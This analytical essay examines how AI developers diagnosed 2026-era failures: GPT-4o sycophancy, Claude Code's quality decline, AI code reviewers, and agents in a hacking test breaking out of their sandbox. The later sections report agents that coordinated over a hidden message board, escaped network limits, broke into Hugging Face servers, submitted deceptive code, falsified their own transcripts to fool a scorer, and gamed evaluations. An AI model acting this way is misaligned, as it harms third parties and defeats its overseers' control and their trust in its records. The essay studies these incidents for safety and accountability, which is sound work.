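The same study gives more reason to suspect memory than there was in May 2025. Placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, including GPT-4o, by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The users were synthetic, and the experiment tested the effect of text placed shortly before the model's answer, so it can't show whether the memory changes in the April update contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

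### Does a fast rollback make the diagnosis less urgent?

OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in the first few days, while its explanation for the sycophancy was still changing. Waiting for a verified diagnosis would have left the sycophantic version in use for longer. A company that can reverse an update in 24 hours has time to investigate properly afterward.

The weakness of this argument is that the investigation can seem optional once complaints subside. Hundreds of millions of people went back to using GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT remained an echo chamber for some users through the spring and summer. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though the article does not establish which version was involved in each case.

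After the rollback, OpenAI also had to decide whether to keep the thumbs-up signal in the next training run, how much weight to give it, and what to do about memory. Reducing the signal's weight might be enough if it was the main cause, but if several changes had combined to cause the problem, another mixture of individually harmless changes could cause it again.

OpenAI made progress without settling this. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On its offline test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, which OpenAI called preliminary, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. All of these measurements are OpenAI's own.

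The improvement does not confirm the diagnosis, because penalising flattery should reduce it whatever the cause. The penalty resembles Anthropic's switch to exact top-k in this respect. But a sycophancy score counteracts only the side effects it measures. Han and colleagues found that their heart-emoji signal sometimes penalised a model for correctly refusing a request, because users rarely reward refusals. If OpenAI's thumbs-up signal had a similar bias, a penalty for flattery might not remove it.

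## Claude Code's quality decline in 2026 and the use of AI reviewers

In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic could not fix the problem by restoring one earlier version, as OpenAI could with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes it had made at different times and for different reasons. One of them had passed human and automated code review. The company later tested whether newer AI reviewers could have caught it, which raises the question of whether the "second person" who checks a diagnosis can be an AI model.

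### Three changes behind one complaint

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The company knew from internal tests that medium effort gave slightly worse answers with much shorter waits, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality.

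When people complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic first made the effort setting easier to see so that users could choose more effort. Most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users preferred better answers |
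| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Quicker, cheaper return to old sessions | The clearing repeated on every later turn |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Coding quality fell |

These dates could mislead an investigator. On 8 and 9 April, after the effort repair, users were still describing Claude as forgetful, so an investigator might have decided that effort had never mattered. After the caching fix on 10 April, Claude Code had none of the three problems for six days. Then the length limit took effect on the same day that a new model, Opus 4.7, arrived. An investigator who saw a new complaint that week could have wrongly concluded that the caching fix had failed or that the new model was worse.

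### The caching fault, turn by turn

Claude writes out its reasoning as it works, and Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back with each new request so that the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic caches the processed text to avoid processing the whole conversation again each time. The cached copy expires after a period of inactivity, which makes the next request slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which someone returns to a 900,000-token conversation and uses a significant share of their allowance on one message.

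Anthropic wanted to make that one message cheaper. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to leave out all but the latest block of reasoning once, then go back to sending the full history. But the instruction to leave out reasoning stayed on for the rest of the session.

Suppose a developer asks Claude to rename a field throughout a database, and goes to lunch after Claude has written three blocks of reasoning. Just after lunch, in the fourth block, Claude works out that the invoices table must keep the old name because the accounting software depends on it.

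| Request | Earlier reasoning Claude should receive | Earlier reasoning it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 3, before lunch | Blocks 1 and 2 | Blocks 1 and 2 |
| 4, after lunch | Block 3 | Block 3 |
| 5 | At least blocks 3 and 4 | Block 4 |
| 6 | At least blocks 3 to 5 | Block 5 |
| 7 | At least blocks 3 to 6 | Block 6 |

At request 5 nothing seems wrong, because Claude still has block 4. By request 6 that block is gone. Claude can see that it renamed the field everywhere except in the invoices table, but not why it made the exception, so it may well rename the field there too and break the accounting software. If the developer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, Claude Code drops even the reasoning from the current turn.

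The same fault made later requests miss the cache. Anthropic believes this is why other users reported that their usage limits were running out too fast. Forgetfulness and high usage look like unrelated problems, so a company that sorted complaints by symptom might have sent them to different teams.

### Why the diagnosis was slow

Anthropic started investigating in early March, before the caching fault existed. At first the complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback, and neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the reported problems.

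Two unrelated experiments then masked the caching fault. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages, and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's engineers also tested public builds, which the first experiment didn't affect, but still missed the fault because of the display change.

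Anthropic describes sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he prompted more in such sessions than in new ones. Here a checker with different working habits might have been more useful than one with more expertise.

Meanwhile, a public argument about the cause had begun. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 of her team's session files. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she dated the decline to around February and linked it to Anthropic's decision to hide the model's reasoning from users. Her team's count of sessions in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day.

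Cherny replied in early April on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. It also kept the raw reasoning out of the stored transcripts, so anyone analyzing those files could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped thinking. He pointed instead to the medium default and to "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how long to think.

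Later, Cherny read five transcripts from a user who was still having trouble. The records showed high effort on every request, which ruled out the medium default as the cause in those sessions. The turns in which Claude invented facts contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He now suspected adaptive thinking alone and suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference. Another tried it, still got poor results, and concluded that it was not the solution.

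Cherny's use of the effort records is a good example of a test that can eliminate a diagnosis. The users' reports were a kind of ablation, but they covered too few sessions to be conclusive. Neither of Cherny's posts mentions the caching fault, which was active at the time. The postmortem, published on 23 April, does not list adaptive thinking as a cause, and Anthropic has not said whether it ruled the feature out. None of the three causes it does list can explain a decline in February. Laurenzo's data may have misled her in the way Cherny described, or something else may have been wrong.

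Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company first implied users were largely to blame, then defended some of the changes as being for users' benefit, and finally acknowledged mistakes. Many customers suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power, though the company says it never degrades its models on purpose. That suspicion concerns Anthropic's motives, and the technical diagnosis doesn't depend on whether it is true.

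Anthropic says it took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching fault. It credits users who posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

### How a broader test found the 3% drop

The length limit was an instruction for Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answers, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt to measure their effects, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

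The earlier tests could have missed the drop because they were too small or too narrow. If a model solves 70% of tasks without the limit and 67% with it, a company needs roughly 3,800 attempts under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if it compares the same tasks under both. But even a very large test will miss the drop if it contains no tasks on which short answers do harm. Anthropic says only that the later set was broader, so narrowness is the more likely explanation.

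Anthropic has not published the number of tasks or the margin of error. A company that runs 20 evaluations should occasionally see a small drop in one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models got worse, and removing one line was a small enough change to justify on moderate evidence.

InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and got better results. InfoQ takes this as validation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted all five habits together, so the improvement does not show that the length instructions caused any of them.

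### What one back-test can show

The caching change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says the company runs its AI review tool on nearly every code change. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the company introduced the tool. This figure doesn't show how often reviewers find the fault that matters.

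After the incident, Anthropic ran the tool again on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6 did not. The fault could therefore be found from the code, without user complaints or live data. Missing context is also a plausible reason the tool missed it originally, and Anthropic responded by adding support for extra repositories.

A single case is very weak evidence of how reliable either model is. If both had a 50% chance of finding the fault, Opus 4.7 would succeed and Opus 4.6 would fail in a quarter of such comparisons. Anthropic also does not report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of the better model and the fuller context.

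The back-test also benefited from hindsight, because Anthropic already knew which change was faulty. It has not said how many false alarms the same set-up raises on harmless changes. Opus 4.7 launched on 16 April, three weeks after the faulty change, so it could hardly have prevented this incident. A more informative back-test would mix several dozen past faults with harmless changes, run each model on all of them several times, and vary the context separately.

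### How often AI reviewers approve bad code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) reports a larger test of this kind. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. Of these, 35 were correct. The other 55 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed stricter tests or a later manual check, so their errors were easy to miss. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

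| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

Even the best reviewer therefore approved almost half of the wrong patches. Effort affected the results, and some approvals at low effort involved almost no checking. Opus accepted 18 patches without any thinking, and 6 of them were wrong. When Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict, so asking the same model again may make a company more confident without giving it new information.

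The real error rate could be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, an AI coder judged that the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting those patches may have been reasonable. Without those 32, the sample is too small to confirm that high effort beats low. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review, although the result does little to promote it.

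The study also bears on shared blind spots. Opus often recognised the bug and remembered the official fix from its training. It accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where that memory seemed decisive, compared with 46% in the others. A reviewer that recognises a problem may be checking whether the patch looks like the known solution, though harder patches might explain some of the gap.

### Would a second model make the same mistake?

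*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

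When a second model checks a diagnosis, repeating the first model's wrong answer is much more dangerous than giving a different wrong answer, which would at least prompt somebody to look again. Suppose the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong. If the two give the same answer in a third of the cases where both are wrong, the second model confirms 17% of the first one's errors. If they give the same answer in 60% of those cases, it confirms 30% and disagrees with the other 70%.

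The overlap can be much larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer. If a second model also got six out of seven of the first model's errors wrong, and gave the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, comparing their answers would reveal only about 25% of the first model's errors.

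*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction and the human figures come from an earlier study.

All of these experiments used questions with fixed answers, and nobody has yet shown that the same numbers apply to incident diagnoses. Public code reviews cannot provide this evidence either, according to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), because they rarely reveal which model wrote or reviewed the code.

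There is also evidence that models can find their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of code that the same models had written and that a mathematical tool had proved insecure. When asked to look for security flaws, the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This is encouraging, but all the code was insecure, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 89 out of 89. The models were also told what kind of problem to look for, and a specific question such as "What happens after this session has been idle for an hour?" may get a better answer than "Is this change correct?"

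*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer needs something external to compare the code with, because otherwise it can only check the code against itself. Rajiv (2026), in *Never verify a result with the tool that produced it*, gives a practical example. When his program was garbling the tags on his articles, he ran the same article through an unrelated program instead of following his first instinct, which was to record in more detail what his own program was doing. The unrelated program read the tags correctly, which showed him that the fault was in his code rather than in the article.

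Anthropic could have tested the caching fault in a similar way, by counting the blocks of reasoning in each request after a session had been idle for an hour. The count should rise as the session continues. If it stays at one, something is deleting the earlier blocks, regardless of the reviewers' opinion of the code. The engineers would still have needed a build without the two experiments that masked the fault.

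### AI models as investigators

Explaining a failure is harder to automate than reviewing a change, but researchers have tested models on it too. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, collected 90 failures from eight public datasets. All the failures came from online services made up of many small connected programs. The researchers gave each model performance measurements and, where available, logs and records of the calls between programs, and asked it to name the component that caused the failure.

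Three mid-priced models, given simple set-ups that let them choose how to investigate, got the cause right on their first answer in 65% to 77% of cases. Five published AI agents with more elaborate built-in procedures, running on the same models, got it right in 16% to 53% of cases, and methods without language models did so in 6% to 39%. Stronger models with the simple set-ups mostly reached 74% to 87%.

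The agents' built-in procedures sometimes led them to miss the decisive evidence. In one failure, a shopping-cart program could not connect to the inventory program. The log recorded 43 refused connections in the period before the incident and 609 during it, and a model that received the log identified the right component in a single call. One of the published agents can only follow the steps in its procedures, so it won't read the logs unless the procedure it picks includes that step. A human checker with a fixed checklist could miss evidence in the same way.

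These scores probably overstate how well the models would have done on Claude Code. Bi and colleagues excluded incidents that had several faults, left no visible evidence in the data, or occurred in a system that was misbehaving beforehand. Claude Code's decline had three overlapping causes, and the first complaints about it looked like ordinary variation.

A correct answer can also rest on poor evidence. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on another. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding about coding agents, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, did so through chaotic or unverified steps. A lucky guess leaves a second person with no evidence to check. Better models alone may not solve the problem. *How Far Can Root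 Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a test of five models in which the most common types of failure persisted from the weaker models to the stronger ones, and better prompts alone did not eliminate them.

### When is a second check worth the delay?

Suppose a company's diagnoses are wrong 20% of the time, and acting on a wrong one costs users 10 days of degraded service. Without a check, the expected loss is 2 days per incident. A second-person check delays the fix by half a day. It also raises false alarms: if the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the correct diagnoses and each rejection costs a day, that adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 day. The total cost of the check is 0.58 day. (All of these numbers are illustrative, because no developer has published its own.)

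A checker who catches 70% of wrong diagnoses saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 days on average, well above the time the check takes. A checker who shares the first investigator's blind spots and catches only 25% saves 0.5 day, slightly less than the check takes. The check breaks even at a catch rate of 29%. That rate depends heavily on how often the first diagnosis is wrong. If only 5% of diagnoses were wrong, even the better checker would save just 0.35 day.

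Containment can reduce both the loss from waiting for a check and the benefit of checking. If the company first restores an earlier version that removes 90% of the harm, users lose little while they wait, and the loss from the check falls to about 0.06 day. Releasing a wrong fix can still lose 10 days, so both checkers are worth using. If the company can also detect and reverse a failed fix within a day, a checker prevents much less loss.

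| Situation | Cost of the check (days) | Saved by a 70% checker | Saved by a 25% checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 0.58 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Rollback before the check | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Rollback before the check and a one-day limit on failed fixes | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The one-day limit is probably too short for faults like Claude Code's. Anthropic needed 15 days to find and fix the caching fault, and a failed fix that produces no obvious errors could go unnoticed for as long.

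AI reviewers are attractive mainly because they are fast. In the study by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at high effort took a median of 49 seconds per patch and cost an average of 12 cents. Investigating an incident takes longer, but Bi and colleagues allowed at most an hour per case. Because the delay is almost zero, even a reviewer that catches 25% of errors saves far more than it costs, provided that the company keeps its human check as well.

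Human review may weaken when AI reviewers are added. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, describes a process in which five to ten AI agents examine each change while the human reviewer skims most changes and assumes the code works. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of it in their head. Suppose an engineer who would catch 70% of wrong diagnoses alone catches only 40% after relaxing because an AI has already reviewed them. If the AI catches 25% and the two make independent errors, together they catch 55%, less than the 70% the engineer would have caught alone.

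## The Hugging Face attack: outside investigators examine OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. Afterwards, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the evidence and form their own explanation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported doing this after the failures in ChatGPT and Claude.

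The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and about 700 in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

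Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

### A repair that lasted two days

OpenAI had already repaired Artifactory once that month. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and responders then found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of it.

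Over the next two days OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached an outside website, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

The diagnosis behind this repair was true but incomplete. Artifactory did have the flaw that OpenAI blocked, but the agents had also learned to look for such routes, and closing one did not remove that habit. The research model had trained in May and June, while an earlier message board and internet route were open to it. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen during one of the training runs behind the model.

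One team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. While a second person who saw only the July evidence might well have approved the same repair, someone who had also read the May and June records could have asked whether the agents would find another way out.

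Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the technical report, says "should have" instead of "could have".

### How the investigators got the rest of the evidence

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

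The original plan was a single two-day visit. It grew because the investigators kept saying what their evidence could not support.

| Visit (2026) | Evidence from OpenAI | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with answers about how OpenAI had selected them | Clearer picture of the agents' reasoning; most activity in the attack still missing |
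| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of them already supplied | Near-complete chronology |

By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

OpenAI had assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to trace a break-in, but it can leave out what the agents were doing before they turned to Hugging Face, which makes it a poor way to explain what happened.

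Wijk and colleagues measured the gap in the transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those in the transcripts. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and could trace a quarter of those. OpenAI had earlier chosen to proceed with the existing transcripts because a complete set would take much longer to assemble. After its own test confirmed the gap, it invited the investigators back to see a fuller set.

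They ran the test again on that set. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote each one, and identified the likely agent for six more. They estimate that their final data covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The extra data let the investigators correct at least one misreading. They had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, for a stage in a large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that handed out work to hundreds of others. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

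### Did the agents want the answers?

In its first public explanation, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions from its production database. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the models were looking for answers to help them pass the test.

Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion. The agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer, the program that marks ExploitGym tasks, rather than to steal answers. (Here an agent's motive is the goal that best fits its written reasoning and its actions.)

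The order of events supports them. Within hours of setting up the new board's main channel on 8 July, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They could have stopped there if they had only wanted answers, but the attack began on 11 July. The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag as well as whether it was right. They hoped records of other test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked.

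They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got a flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had generated and received full marks without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, contains both explanations. It still calls looking up solutions online a "primary driver" of the incident, but it also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer. Both explanations may hold for different agents or at different times. For example, OpenAI describes one agent that was searching for ExploitGym solutions on 9 July. But the explanation based on beliefs about the scorer fits the main attack better. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so the two reports do not settle the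 difference.

The motive matters because each explanation points to a different repair.

| Suspected motive | Corrective action it suggests | Weakness if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing answers | Put solutions out of reach and penalise looking them up | Agents that can already generate the flags carry on |
| Understanding the scorer | Remove impossible tasks, reward agents for reporting them, and protect the scorer | Agents may still look for solutions to tasks that are possible but hard |
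| Helping other agents | Close unofficial channels and train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | An agent working alone may still cheat |

Telling the agents the truth about the scorer would have been a bad fix. They would probably have submitted the generated flags and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have had inflated scores for hacking ability and no break-in to alert it to the cheating.

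OpenAI's announced remedies address all three motives. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, rewarding models for identifying broken tasks or stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Making several changes at once is reasonable when the diagnosis is uncertain, and the isolation should help whatever the motive was. But if the behaviour stops, OpenAI will find it hard to tell which change stopped it.

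The evidence that the impossible tasks were to blame is strong but incomplete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and they presumably spent longer on tasks they could not solve. Running the same agents without the unsolved tasks would help separate the two effects, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators reported doing this.

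OpenAI did test the effect of running ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that it uses for ChatGPT customers. With both in place, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is useful evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, but it does not show whether the software or the instructions caused the drop, or why the models behaved as they did without them.

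### How reliable was the outside investigation?

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say they could not feasibly have done the investigation in that time without this help, but they call the AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

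GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so there was a particular risk that it shared the agents' blind spots. The investigators found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but could not rule them out.

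This weakens some findings more than others. The investigators based their conclusion about motive partly on messages they could put in order, and OpenAI agrees that many agents already had the flags. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends much more on AI scans, and a sympathetic reader could easily have missed the cases where they did.

The agents falsified passages in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so that the record did not match what they had done. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human readers. Every case the investigators found was a small and fairly obvious test, but their first scan for deception had missed these cases, and more careful falsification would be harder to find.

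OpenAI's account is difficult to reconcile with that of Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report explains whether they do. Anyone who checks a diagnosis against an agent's transcript should compare the transcript with a record that the agent could not change. The message board was only a partial substitute for such a record, because the investigators could not entirely rule out tampering there either.

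The investigators also could not question the research model behind most of the attack or run it again. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This was sensible containment, but it meant that the investigators could not reproduce the behaviour, or change what the agents believed about the scorer and see whether they still attacked.

### What had OpenAI verified before work resumed?

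OpenAI's first steps after the discovery did not depend on knowing the agents' motive. On 19 July it began stopping the active ExploitGym runs, and the next day it blocked the evaluation entirely and cut back the test environment's network access. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. In August it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, the day both reports came out, it said some research was slowly resuming under new controls while its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

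By then, CrowdStrike had helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models did and whom it affected. METR and Redwood had examined the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration during the main week of the attack. OpenAI gave its own account of how training had produced the behaviour, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies were also outside the investigators' remit. OpenAI says the remedies went through its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, and that a safety committee of its foundation's board provides oversight. OpenAI has not published what the reviewers asked, what they changed, or whether anyone had to approve the diagnosis before training restarted, though the reviews may have been thorough. Readers can therefore tell little from the outside report's publication about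 whether the repairs were right.

OpenAI tested its current system for monitoring models' reasoning and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but like Anthropic's back-test of its code reviewers, it benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not give a false alarm rate.

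A new rule for severe alerts may matter more. It requires responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff let the evaluation continue after linking an alert to its agents.

The repairs did not prevent another escape. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later announced a wider pause. The escape is evidence that the network restrictions were still incomplete, much as they had been after the July rebuild. It does very little to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and an outside investigation limited to that question could hardly have prevented the escape.

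### The dispute over access

Critics object that OpenAI had too much control over what the investigators could see and say. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the message boards that agents had used during training in May and the agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

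The investigators could answer seven agreed questions. Six resembled questions from a general list that METR had published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. They found that it had, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But they could not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could therefore confirm that the test was faulty, but could not determine how much of the fault lay in the model.

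OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI commented on drafts too, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. As a safeguard, they opened the report by stating that OpenAI had made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions.

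In an unusually frank reply from METR, Wijk and colleagues say they knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and redacted. They stand by their substantive claims and point out that OpenAI readily provided answers and additional data.

OpenAI was not obliged to give METR anything beyond what it had agreed to, and a report that led companies to refuse all access would leave the public with only the developers' own accounts. The investigators did disagree with OpenAI's original explanation of the motive, and their complaints about missing data got results. But an investigator who needs an invitation to the next incident has a reason to be gentle about this one, and readers cannot tell which sentences that incentive softened. This dependence matters more than the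 free credits. A developer could reduce it by agreeing in advance to let investigators choose their questions and publish their findings, redacting only specific secrets.

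## Anthropic's 2026 agent incidents: faulty test or faulty model

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the tests, which should have had no internet connection. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

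If the test was faulty, Anthropic should seal the test environment and write clearer instructions. If the model was faulty, Anthropic has to change how it trains the model, because the same behaviour could appear outside tests. Both explanations can be true, and a company that has repaired the test may not go on to check the model.

### An explanation in a week

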